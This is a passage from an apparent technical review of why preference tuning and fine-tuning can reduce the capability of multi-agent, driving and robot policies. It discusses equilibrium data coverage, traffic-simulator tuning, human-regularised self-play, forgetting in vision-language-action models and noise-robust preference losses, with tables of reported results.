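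Another possible cause is specific to teams. The training algorithm updates each boat on its own rewards. All the pursuers receive the reward for an interception, but only a boat that leaves its preferred position loses preference reward. At a high $\lambda$, each boat would do best if another one left its position to intercept, and the evader may get through while they all wait. The inequality above would not apply in this case, because it assumes that the boats jointly maximise the total reward.

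Plotting both the learned reward and the script's measure of satisfaction against $\lambda$ would help separate these causes. If the learned reward kept rising while satisfaction fell, the problem would be in the reward model. If both fell, the problem would be in training or coordination. Kim and colleagues found that making 10% of the labels deliberately wrong lowered the reward model's accuracy by at most about 4 points, but they did not tune policies with the resulting reward model.

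### What data a team needs

Theory gives a further reason to expect trouble when a team learns from recordings of its own behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a different team from those behind *GRAPE* and *SafeVLA*, measure how far a joint policy is from equilibrium by the Nash gap,

$$\text{Nash-gap}(\pi) = \sum_i \Big[\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)\Big],$$

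where $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the others. Each term is what one agent could gain by changing alone.

For a single agent, recordings of the best policy are enough to learn it, because a cautious method can safely treat everything it has not seen as bad. Zhang and colleagues prove that recordings of an equilibrium are not enough in a game. Suppose all the recordings show two cars taking turns, and each car earns 1. Taking turns is an equilibrium if jumping the queue would earn a car 0, but not if it would earn 2. The recordings are identical in both cases, so no method can tell the cases apart. A cautious method would assume that queue-jumping earns little, and so would treat taking turns as stable even if queue-jumping would earn 2.

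Under the paper's assumptions, which include rewards that are linear in known features, the data are sufficient if they cover every case in which one agent deviates from the equilibrium while the others follow it. If five boats each choose among three headings, for example, a single joint choice and its one-boat deviations make up only 11 of the 243 possible combinations.

The compared runs must also differ in the moves being evaluated. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) separates coverage of transitions (what happens after each action) from coverage of rewards. Preferences reveal rewards only through differences between two runs, so if every recorded run opens with the same moves, no number of comparisons will show what those moves are worth.

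Zhang and colleagues tested these ideas with simulated preferences, including in Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a small kitchen. They kept the number of recorded runs at 960 and varied the players that produced them.

| Recorded runs | Average return in Overcooked |
|---|---|
| Equal parts experts, weaker players, random players, and an expert paired with a weaker player | 238.9 |
| Half experts, a quarter random players, a quarter an expert paired with a weaker player | 221.8 |
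| Three quarters experts, a quarter random players | 35.3 |
| Experts only | 3.4 |

Comparing the middle two rows is the most informative because they differ only in whether a quarter of the runs pair an expert with a weaker player. The failure with experts alone is simpler to explain because comparisons between nearly equal runs contain little information about what makes a run good. The result also depends on the game. In a task where two agents tell each other which landmark to visit, the first three mixtures did equally well and only the all-expert data did badly. In a chasing game that required precise movement, the quality of the recordings mattered more than their variety.

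These agents learned from the recordings alone and did not start from a skilled policy, so the numbers do not measure how much capability preference fine-tuning removes. But the comparisons used for preference tuning usually come from the pretrained team's own runs, which resemble the all-expert data. Replacing one agent at a time with a weaker or differently trained one would be an easy way to improve those comparisons.

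Mu and colleagues find an equilibrium more directly. In their idealised procedure, one agent at a time tries a new policy while the rest keep theirs, and it adopts the new policy if its expert prefers the result. The procedure stops when no expert prefers any further change, so the outcome is an equilibrium, provided the experts judge consistently. That equilibrium may still be a poor one. The corridor robots, for example, could stay on the left forever, because the first robot to move to the right would cause collisions. The practical version, which trains new agents on a combination of learned rewards, performed about as well as training on the true reward.

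### Tuning traffic models

Traffic simulators contain many more agents, up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a scene. Developers pretrain them to imitate recorded traffic, then judge them by a realism score. The simulator produces 32 versions of a scene, and the score measures how probable the real recording is under the distribution of speeds, distances, collisions and other features in those versions. Realism is the task here, and tuning is meant to improve it by bringing the model closer to human driving.

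Ranking such scenes by hand can take more than 40 seconds per ranking, according to *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, labelling as many episodes as in the boat experiment would take 111 hours for each preference. Tian and Goel therefore produced rankings automatically in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025). They generated 64 simulations of each scene, treated the 16 closest to the real recording as preferred and the 16 furthest from it as rejected, and tuned the model with a loss similar to DPO. They measured closeness using collisions, distance to the road edge, clearance from other road users, control effort and speed.

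| What determined the ranking | Realism (0.721 before tuning) |
|---|---|
| All five features | 0.739 |
| Collisions only | 0.724 |
| Average distance from the recorded paths | 0.714 |
| Progress only | 0.710 |
| Comfort only | 0.705 |

The same model improved or deteriorated depending on the criteria used to rank preferences. Performance fell when the ranking used progress or comfort alone, which Tian and Goel attribute to more frequent collisions. A model that learns to prefer only smoothness, for example, may no longer brake hard when it needs to.

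The effect of tuning also depended on the amount of preference data. Tuning made the model less realistic when there were few rankings per scene, but with more rankings it improved realism. At the same KL divergence from the pretrained model, more data gave better results, although moving too far from that model eventually reduced realism even with plenty of data.

Fine-tuning can lower a policy's test score even when that score is the reward. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, both rewarded and tested their model on its realism score. The model scored 0.7734 before tuning, and 0.7611 after tuning with PPO, 0.7682 with DPO and 0.7701 with GRPO, which rates each simulation against others of the same scene. Only their own method, which rewards simulations that score above a fixed threshold of 0.77, raised the score,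 to 0.7740.

Pei and colleagues blame PPO's failure on the difficulty of training its value network, and the other two failures on a bias towards whichever simulations the model produced. The three declines are much larger than the gain of 0.0006, which could easily be noise. In their test of the KL weight, a tenfold smaller weight gave 0.7732 and a tenfold larger one gave 0.7724, and neither differs convincingly from 0.7740.

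Ahmadi and colleagues also tune on realism, but calculate each simulation's contribution by removing it from the set and measuring how much the joint score changes. This assigns credit to each simulation, but not to the individual cars within it. On the leaderboard that Pei and colleagues reproduce, the resulting model scores 0.7844, compared with 0.7814 without this tuning.

Another option is to leave the pretrained model unchanged. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), a frozen simulator proposes several next moves for all the agents, a second network scores the scene each would lead to, and the system makes the higher-scoring moves more probable. A bad preference score can still produce bad driving, but switching off the second network restores the original model exactly.

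### Self-play held close to human behaviour

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself, and the copies can settle on conventions that nobody else uses. A common remedy is a KL penalty for moving away from a policy that imitates people. Experiments with this penalty mostly train new agents, but they show how staying close to human behaviour affects success with different partners.

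In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained policies to drive simulated cars to a destination without crashing or leaving the road. They also penalized some of these policies for departing from a separate policy fitted to a small amount of human driving. They then tested each trained policy with copies of itself and with recordings of human traffic.

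| Human driving data | Success in recorded traffic | At-fault collisions in recorded traffic | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

A test counts as a success only if the car reaches its destination without leaving the road and without any collision, whoever causes it. With ten minutes of data, the car caused fewer collisions in recorded traffic, but its success rate fell by 2.6 percentage points, partly because collisions it did not cause rose from 0.6% to 2.5% of tests. The result therefore looks like a loss of capability or a gain depending on whether one measures only success or only at-fault collisions. With 30 minutes or more, success recovered and collisions among copies also fell, which suggests that the loss came from a poor model of human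 driving rather than from human-like driving itself.

Other measures got worse. With 30 minutes of data, cars left the road in 1.4% of tests with recorded traffic, up from 0.6%. The human-like cars also took an average of 64 steps to finish an episode, up from 38. Cornelisse and colleagues regard the slower driving as an improvement because the original cars were rushing through narrow gaps, but it would lower their score on a benchmark that rewarded speed. Recorded cars cannot react, so these tests only approximate driving among people.

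Training partners also affect how well a policy performs. Cars trained alone among recorded traffic had at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of tests with such traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of tests with copies of themselves, because they had adapted to partners whose behavior never changed.

A human-like reference policy can also help with credit assignment. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a large pretrained traffic model to rate how human-like each car's action was at every step, instead of giving one score to the whole scene. This raised the realism score of self-play driving from 0.710 to 0.741.

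The clearest evidence on partners comes from Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players must cooperate to make progress although only one can win. In the version researchers use, players cannot send messages. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained with a penalty for departing from human play. Against a varied population of other agents, two versions averaged 28% and 29% of the points, where an equal share would be 14.3%. DORA, a self-play agent trained without human data, averaged 13%. In a tournament with 62 human participants, the same two versions averaged 27% and 26%, and DORA again averaged 13%, although it does very well when it plays with copies of itself.

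One of the comparison agents, DNVI, is closer to fine-tuning, because it began by imitating human players and then trained by self-play without a penalty. Despite this start, it averaged 15%, hardly better than DORA, and it predicted human moves less accurately as training went on. The score rose to 20% when Bakhtin and colleagues stopped the changing policy from influencing the self-play games.

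Keeping an agent close to human play does not necessarily make it weaker. In earlier Diplomacy experiments, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) varied the penalty for departing from human play in an agent that plans its moves. With a weight of 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation and scored much higher. With a weight of 0.001, it was stronger and more human-like than an agent that planned with no penalty. How much staying close to human play matters depends on the game. DORA's method used no human data and reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where the agent has no partners to cooperate with.

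## The view that costs come from drift away from the pretrained policy

Plain DPO ruined Wu and colleagues' packing policy even though the preferred examples showed how to do the task properly. A third view of capability losses attributes such failures to drift away from the pretrained policy. Preference tuning changes weights that the policy also uses for everything else, so its behaviour changes in ways that the labels did not specify. According to this view, some capability would be lost even if preference and task agreed completely, and the size of the loss would depend mainly on how far training moves the policy.

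If drift causes the capability loss, then limiting unwanted changes to the policy, for example by mixing in old training data, should restore the lost skill without making the policy any less preferred. When the loss comes instead from a conflict between the preference and the task, regaining skill means satisfying the preference less.

### How a change in one situation spreads

Suppose a training step makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$ by moving the weights $\theta$ a small distance $\epsilon$ along the gradient of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. To a first approximation, the same step changes the log probability of any other action $a'$ in any other state $s'$ by

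$$\epsilon\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a' \mid s')^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

If the policy were a table with a separate entry for each state, this product would be zero for every other state. A neural network uses the same weights for every camera image, so a step that teaches a robot to hold a cup upright can also slightly change how it reaches for a drawer. The drawer demonstrations would have corrected this change during pretraining, but a tuning set that contains only cups can't, and later steps may add to it.

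Small changes to a policy matter a lot in control because each action determines what the robot sees next. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, and each step has a 0.1% chance of an error from which the policy can't recover. The policy succeeds in $0.999^{200}$, or 82%, of attempts. If drift raises the chance of error to 0.2% per step, success falls to 67%, although a test of single actions would hardly detect the difference.

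Drift can also remove the ability to recover from mistakes. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, trained video-game agents to run to a jumppad, a platform that launches the character to another island. Agents trained only on 300 clean runs kept running into the wall behind the jumppad when they missed it. Agents trained on general play before the clean runs sometimes turned round and tried again, which never happened in the clean runs. A policy that drifted towards the clean runs could lose this skill and still behave the same when it makes no mistakes.

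Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on how much an old task can suffer. Their proof concerns models that write answers word by word, but it carries over to control, because the probabilities of the world's responses are the same for both policies and cancel. For attempts of $T$ steps,

$$\big|S(\pi_{\text{old}}) - S(\pi_{\text{new}})\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\,\bar{D}},$$

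where $S$ is the success rate on the old task and $\bar{D}$ is the average of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}})$ per step, in the states that the old policy visits on that task. With 200 steps, a guarantee of losing no more than 5 points requires an average divergence below 0.000025. This is a worst case, and real losses are usually far smaller. The more important detail is where the divergence has to be small. The KL penalty in preference tuning normally covers only states from the tuning task, so it can be close to zero there while the policy changes freely elsewhere.

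### Human corrections and old skills

Xia and colleagues come closest to testing this view with preference methods on a VLA model. In their method, HAPO, an operator watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail. The ten actions before each takeover count as bad, and the operator's corrections and the robot's other actions count as good. A robot usually can't return to the moment before a mistake to try something else, so HAPO builds on KTO, which does not need paired examples.

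Xia and colleagues also had to deal with the way OpenVLA represents movement. The model divides each dimension of movement into bins and picks a bin as a language model picks a word. If it picks the bin next to the right one, the robot's hand goes almost exactly where it should, and if it picks a distant bin, the hand may hit something. The standard loss looks only at the probability of the right bin, so it can't tell these errors apart. HAPO converts the bins back into movements, measures the distance $l_i$ between the policy's action and the recorded one, and sets the weight of each example in a batch by its share of the total distance:

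$$w_i = \frac{l_i}{\sum_j l_j}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{good}} = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w_i}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{bad}} = e^{-\beta_U w_i}.$$

With both constants set to 10 for illustration, a good example with 2% of the total distance gets a weight of 0.18, and one with 30% gets 0.95. For bad examples with the same percentages, the weights are 0.82 and 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on corrections the policy still gets wrong and mistakes it still makes.

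In one experiment, Xia and colleagues tuned and tested the policy in the same scenes, with 50 recorded attempts per task. Sirius is an imitation method like DAgger, but it gives extra weight to the operator's corrections. TPO is the trajectory-wise method from *GRAPE*.

| Task | Before tuning | DAgger | Sirius | DPO | TPO | KTO | HAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 44% | 42% | 34% | 52% | 54% | 48% | 60% |
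| Stack three blocks | 46% | 50% | 52% | 46% | 54% | 52% | 54% |
| Three-piece assembly | 44% | 36% | 34% | 28% | 40% | 46% | 46% |
| Square on peg | 28% | 28% | 38% | 22% | 18% | 32% | 32% |
| Mean | 40.5% | 39.0% | 39.5% | 37.0% | 41.5% | 44.5% | 48.0% |

The paper reports a mean of 43.5% for KTO, but KTO's four scores average 44.5%. HAPO's gain of 7.5 points has a 95% interval of about −2 to 17. DPO's poor result may have little to do with drift, because Xia and colleagues created the rejected actions by adding random noise to the policy's own actions, so DPO never trained on a real failure.

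Xia and colleagues also tuned the policy in altered scenes and retested it in the original ones, which bears more directly on forgetting.

| Method | Changed scenes | Original scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 21.3% | 39.3% |
| DAgger | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| Sirius | 18.7% | 28.0% |
| DPO | 14.0% | 33.3% |
| TPO | 19.3% | 35.3% |
| KTO | 24.0% | 39.3% |
| HAPO | 28.0% | 45.3% |

The two imitation methods lost 9 and 11 points in the original scenes, although half of their tuning trajectories came from those scenes. The operators were demonstrating how to succeed, so the labels contained no preference that could conflict with the task. The losses therefore fit the drift view well. They were also largest where the scene had changed most for the robot. The score on three-piece assembly fell from 44% to 30% with DAgger and to 18% with Sirius, while the score on stacking, where only the background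 had changed, did not fall.

Xia and colleagues attribute the preference methods' smaller losses to the reference policy, which imitation does not use. This is plausible, but the preference methods also learned from failures, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. DPO lost 6 points even though it has a reference policy. The differences are also imprecise with 150 trials per method, and only the loss for Sirius is clearly distinguishable from chance. HAPO's gain in the original scenes comes mostly from stacking, which rose from 46% to 62%, while three-piece assembly fell by 4 points.

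The preference method TPO lowered the success rate of $\pi_0$-FAST, a stronger VLA model that also picks its movements from a list. On the coffee and stacking tasks, $\pi_0$-FAST's average success fell from 66% to 50% with TPO, whereas OpenVLA's had risen from 45% to 54%. HAPO raised $\pi_0$-FAST's average to 75%, and DAgger left it almost unchanged at 65%. The preferences and tasks were the same for both models, so a conflict between the preferences and the tasks can't explain why TPO helped one model and harmed the other. A more skilled policy has more ability to lose if it is changed carelessly, though with 50 trials per task the size of the drop is uncertain.

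### Learning from the policy's own attempts

Forgetting also depends on where the training data comes from. Imitation follows the gradient of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ for the actions in a fixed dataset, which makes those actions more likely even if the policy would rarely have taken them. On-policy RL weights the same gradient by how much better each action turned out than expected, but it uses only actions the policy has just taken, so it can't suddenly give a high probability to an action the policy never takes.

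A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, and the KL penalty is very weak, the ideal tuned policy is the pretrained policy restricted to its successful attempts. No other policy that always succeeds is closer to the original. If the original succeeds with probability $p$, the KL divergence between them is $\log(1/p)$, or 0.51 for a success rate of 60%. A dataset might instead demonstrate a technique that the policy uses in 1% of attempts. Copying that technique every time takes the policy to a divergence of at least $\log 100$, or 4.6, even if the result is no more successful. (The calculation leaves out luck in how the world responds.)

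*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that on-policy RL is biased towards solutions close to the original model, and that the KL divergence from that model, rather than the choice of algorithm, determines how much a model forgets. Its experiments used moderate-sized language models and toy networks. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, even though the researchers measured it only on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a much weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. It also found that imitating answers generated by RL reduced forgetting, so the source of the data seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

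Both results may be right if new and old tasks differ more in some experiments than in others. Luo and colleagues argue that divergence on the new task is informative about old tasks only when the two are similar. The mechanism is also unsettled, since *RL's Razor* does not explain why a larger divergence on a new task should disrupt old knowledge. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that on-policy attempts with the same reward differed greatly in their divergence from the previous policy, and that these differences correlated strongly with forgetting. Their method therefore adjusts the reward of each attempt to favour retention.

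Preference methods differ in whether their data comes from the policy being tuned. Chen and colleagues tuned their pushing policy on its own fresh attempts. *GRAPE* used fixed pairs that the policy being tuned had produced. Moletta and colleagues used human demonstrations of a different fold, and HAPO mixes the robot's actions with an operator's. If the argument about on-policy data is right, these methods should cause different amounts of forgetting even when people express the same preference.

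### VLA models that forget little

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) report the most optimistic results in *Simple Recipe Works*. They trained VLA models by RL on one simulated task after another, rewarding only task success, and never returned to earlier tasks. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries. Across three groups of tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by at most 1 point on average, and success on tasks held out from training rose by 3 to 6 points.

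Removing any one of three ingredients undid this:

| Version | Trained tasks, before → after | Average fall after learning a task | Held-out tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, LoRA and a large pretrained model | 56.9% → 81.2% | 0.3 points | 51.5% → 57.1% |
| Imitation instead of RL | 56.9% → 29.9% | 78.7 points | 51.5% → 1.1% |
| Small policy instead of a large one | 66.8% → 13.1% | 11.4 points | 56.2% → 0.0% |
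| All weights trained, without LoRA | 56.9% → 7.3% | 40.9 points | 51.5% → 0.0% |

The small policy's figure of 11.4 points looks mild only because the measure counts losses after the policy finishes training on a task. A policy that learns little can therefore show only a small loss, even if it has already lost most of its pretrained skill.

Hu and colleagues explain the benefit of size geometrically. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so a model with billions of weights has room for changes that barely affect old skills. Real gradients are not random, so they also measured how strongly the new task's gradient fell on weights important to pretraining. The large model scored 0.02 and the small one 0.16. But they scaled each model's scores by its own most important weight, so the comparison between models is rather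 loose.

LoRA's benefit does not seem to come only from the low rank of its updates. When Hu and colleagues raised the rank from 32 to 512, the average fall was still only 0.6 points, even though the changes then had about the same average rank as in full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changed a few layers far more than the rest, and its total change was about ten times as large as LoRA's by one standard measure. A much lower learning rate might therefore have prevented some of the damage from full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues also report that models with diffusion action heads often need tighter limits, such as a lower rank, and suspect that these models drift more easily. This matters for preference tuning because many preference-tuned policies use diffusion.

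Imitation can also preserve old skills if the policy keeps training on old data. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes training $\pi_0$ and GR00T N1.5 on ten tasks in sequence while replaying a fifth of the data from each earlier task. Averaged over four groups of tasks, $\pi_0$ lost nothing on earlier tasks and GR00T lost 3 points, while three small policies lost 13 to 25. Without replay, the large models lost 56 to 76 points in the two groups tested, so their resistance to forgetting depends on replaying some old data.

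The same study found that a few steps of further training restored skills that had seemed lost, so the policy had evidently kept much of the underlying knowledge. The robot still performs worse until it is retrained, but the result suggests that the damage can often be repaired with little training.

### VLA models that forget a lot

Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*, had $\pi_0$-FAST attempt ten simulated tasks and used a separate detector to find when the policy was uncertain. For the five tasks that most needed help, they recorded demonstrations from those moments to the end of the task. After imitating only these demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 28.4% of 500 attempts, down from 59.8%. On the other five tasks, success fell from 87.6% to 56.4%.

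Success on the tasks the policy had trained on fell from 32.0% to 0.4%. A demonstration that starts from a difficult moment halfway through a task doesn't show how to begin it, so the policy may have lost the ability to reach the situations it had just learned to handle. This is drift within a single task, in states that the tuning data never covers. Preference data from short clips around mistakes could have the same gap.

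Mixing in all the old demonstrations raised overall success to 72.4%, with 49.2% on the difficult tasks and 95.6% on the five others. Replaying old data only for the difficult tasks let success on the others fall to 83.6%. A learning rate at least a hundred times smaller protected the old skills almost as well as full replay, at 91.2%, but barely improved performance on the difficult tasks. A penalty on changing important weights gave nearly the same result. Changing the policy less to prevent drift can therefore also prevent learning. Full replay largely avoided this trade-off because it specified which behaviour to keep.

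*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an even larger fall, in a skill that robot tests don't measure. When researchers trained a vision-language network only on robot data, its score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary picture questions did not prevent the decline. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score near zero probably means that the network had stopped giving usable answers, and is weak evidence of how well it could still recognize objects.

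On-policy RL can also reduce performance on earlier tasks. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models, without a robot, on five kinds of reasoning task in sequence, from medical pictures to navigation and financial charts. With GSPO, a recent RL method, and rewards for correct answers, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1% when tested on each task just after learning it, but 55.9% at the end of the sequence. With imitation, the average fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%.

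They also tested the usual KL penalty, which is measured on the current task, using another RL method, GRPO. The penalty reduced the fall on this model from 10.9 points to 6.5, but it did not consistently raise final accuracy on models of other sizes, and it made new tasks harder to learn. Their own method, which discourages further changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, reduced the fall to 2.4 points. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights hardly helped.

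### Why the results differ

Most of this evidence does not involve preferences. The measures below differ somewhat between studies, but the sizes of the losses are still informative.

| Study and method | What tuning rewarded | Training data | Change in earlier skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, RL | Task success | Own attempts | −1 to +2 points |
| Hu and colleagues, imitation | Matching demonstrations | Demonstrations of the new task | −79 |
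| *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models*, no replay | Matching demonstrations | Demonstrations of the new task | −56 to −76 |
| Karli and Fitzgerald, no replay | Matching demonstrations | Demonstrations from difficult moments | −31 |
| Karli and Fitzgerald, full replay | Matching demonstrations | The same, with all old data | +8 |
| Luo and colleagues, GSPO | Correct answers | Own answers | −14 |
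| Xia and colleagues, two imitation methods | Matching demonstrations | Corrections, with some old data | −9 to −11 |
| Xia and colleagues, four preference methods | Preferences | Corrections and failures, with some old data | −6 to +6 |

The contrast between on-policy and fixed data is the best supported, because when Hu and colleagues changed only this, the average drop grew from 0.3 points with on-policy data to 78.7 with fixed data. But fixed data did little harm when it included enough old examples, and on-policy training did harm when Hu and colleagues removed LoRA. The cost seems to depend on whether anything in training preserves old behaviour. Replay does this directly, while on-policy learning and small updates do it indirectly by keeping the policy close to where it started.

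Similarity between tasks probably explains much of what remains. Within each of Hu and colleagues' task groups, the tasks share a robot and many movements, so practising one also exercises the skills needed for the others, which would explain why tasks held out from training improved. A medical question and a navigation puzzle have much less in common. Luo and colleagues similarly criticise earlier RL studies, which they say relied on narrow tasks or on old datasets that the models might have seen in pretraining. A household robot tuned to handle glasses gently could well keep its skill with cups but lose some of its skill with a vacuum cleaner, and a test on other kitchen tasks would not detect that loss.

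A policy can stay close to a reference without learning more slowly. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) used RL with a task-success reward to train OpenVLA with LoRA. After a million steps, plain PPO succeeded in 75% of familiar and 64% of unfamiliar situations. PPO with a temporary KL penalty towards a policy trained on 2,000 demonstrations succeeded in 93% and 77%. Plain PPO reached about the same level after two million steps, so the penalty saved training time rather than preventing a permanent loss. The penalty also supplied information from demonstrations that plain PPO did not use. When VPT's developers removed the KL penalty from the game agent's training, it collapsed after some initial progress, which they attributed to forgetting.

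### Preference tuning in driving

A driving experiment in *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) separates preference tuning from imitation more clearly. It started with a model pretrained to predict a car's path over the next five seconds. The model proposed 12 paths for each scene, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, chose the best. DPO then trained the driving model to prefer that path to each of the other 11.

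Each test scene came with three paths that people had rated from 0 to 10. Xu and colleagues scored the model's path by comparing it with these three, and also measured its average distance from the highest-rated one.

| Training | Rating | Distance from the best-liked path |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Preference tuning | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the best-liked path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
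| Imitation and preference tuning | 8.16 | 2.88 m |
| Imitation and preference tuning on human ratings | 8.01 | 2.67 m |

Preference tuning alone improved the rating slightly and increased the distance by 22%. The labels do not seem to be the reason, because the paths Gemini chose were on average 2.95 m from the best-liked path, compared with 3.19 m for the model's most likely paths. Training on choices closer to human driving still moved the model further from it. Drift from the pretrained policy would explain this, although a fault in the DPO loss could have the same effect.

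Adding imitation more than removed the loss. Imitation may have helped by keeping the model close to the pretrained policy, but it also taught the model which paths people liked best, and the distance measure uses those same paths. Continuing to imitate the original pretraining data would be a cleaner test of the drift explanation, because it would limit drift without adding human ratings. The experiment does show that preference tuning need not increase the distance, since adding preference pairs to imitation reduced it from 3.08 m to 2.88 m.

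The distance is also an imperfect measure of driving skill, because a car can often take several good paths and a model that chooses a different good one will score badly. Xu and colleagues compared predicted paths with rated ones without letting the model drive, so their figures exclude any errors that would build up on the road.

### Narrower behaviour in game agents

A policy can lose useful behaviour while its success rate rises. Jelley and colleagues pretrained their game agent on 9,875 hours of human play, after which it reached one of three jumppads in 56% of episodes. Training it to imitate 300 clean runs, 100 for each jumppad, raised this to 89%. They then used RL to make the agent prefer a particular jumppad, with a reward model trained on program-generated comparisons.

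The agent learned to go to the left jumppad reliably, but its success rate for the right one was only about 40% after 9,600 episodes, roughly a day of play. Jelley and colleagues traced the difference to the earlier imitation stage. Half of all episodes began on the right-hand side, but only 1% of the tuned agent's successful runs to the right jumppad started there. From those positions, the agent almost never went to the right jumppad, so it was almost never rewarded for doing so. When they tuned the original agent instead, it learned the two preferences more evenly, but more slowly and with a lower final success rate.

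Demonstrations caused the narrowing, but preference tuning could cause it in the same way. On-policy RL is particularly poor at recovering a route that the policy has almost abandoned, because it can only strengthen what the policy already does. This is also why it is good at preserving old skills. Jelley and colleagues solved the problem by having the agent imitate the highest-reward fifth of its recorded runs before RL began. The agent then learned to reach the right jumppad reliably within the same number of episodes.

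Measuring this cost in a preference-tuned robot would require a second round of tuning. Researchers could tune a pretrained policy to pass obstacles on the left, then train both the tuned policy and the original to pass on the right, and compare how many labels and attempts each needs.

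## The view that costs come from bad labels and unsuitable training losses

DPO may have performed poorly in Xia and colleagues' experiments because they generated the rejected actions artificially, rather than because preference tuning itself is harmful. A fourth view explains much of the evidence in a similar way, attributing declines in capability to wrong labels, inaccurate reward models, and training losses designed for text. If this view is right, better methods should restore task success while the policy still follows the preference.

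The natural test keeps the task, the preference and the pretrained policy fixed, and changes only the labels or the loss.

### One preference, several losses

Vatsa and colleagues ran such a test in simulation. They pretrained a diffusion policy on each of five tasks that a robot can do in more than one way, then tuned it towards one of those ways with their method, RoDiF. For obstacle avoidance, they collected 20 runs that passed on the left and 20 on the right. They paired every left-hand run with every right-hand run, which gave 400 comparisons. To imitate human error, they reversed the labels of a random 20% or 30% of the pairs.

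DPO copes badly with such errors because of where it puts its weight. Let $x_i$ be the number inside DPO's logistic function for comparison $i$, which is positive when the policy ranks the pair as the label does. The gradient of $-\log\sigma(x_i)$ has size $\sigma(-x_i)$, which is 0.5 at $x_i = 0$ and 0.99 at $x_i = -5$. A policy that has learned the preference disagrees most with the wrong labels, so those are the labels that DPO weights most heavily. RoDiF treats each comparison as a vote between 0 and 1. Leaving out two scaling constants, its loss is

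$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(x_i) - (1-\gamma)N\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\gamma$ is an estimate of the share of wrong labels. At $x_i = -5$ the slope of $\sigma(x_i)$ is below 0.007, so a label that the policy strongly contradicts hardly affects training. Once the votes exceed the required total, the loss flattens and the policy can ignore the remaining labels.

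| Task | Success before tuning | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | Preference satisfaction: before → clean → 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 78.0% | 88.0% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 20% → 88% → 84% |
| Push blocks | 57.7% | 52.6% | 56.1% | 54.0% | 20% → 68% → 66% |
| Sort blocks | 82.0% | 83.9% | 79.4% | 84.0% | 23% → 38% → 33% |
| Align a box | 5.0% | 12.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 82% → 90% → 86% |
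| Stack blocks | 23.0% | 28.8% | 25.0% | 27.0% | 26% → 52% → 41% |

Vatsa and colleagues write that success rose slightly. With clean labels, it rose on four tasks but fell by 5 points on pushing, where it stayed below its starting level with every set of labels. Neither this fall nor the gain on obstacle avoidance is firmly established. With the stated 100 test runs per policy, the 95% interval for pushing runs from about a 9-point rise to a 19-point fall, and the interval for the gain on obstacle avoidance runs from about 0 to 20 points. The alignment and stacking tests used only 20 runs.

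The wrong labels may also have been easier to overcome than real labeling errors. Each left-hand run appeared in 20 comparisons, so it still won about 16 of them after 20% of the labels were flipped at random. A person who consistently misjudged the same run would do more damage.

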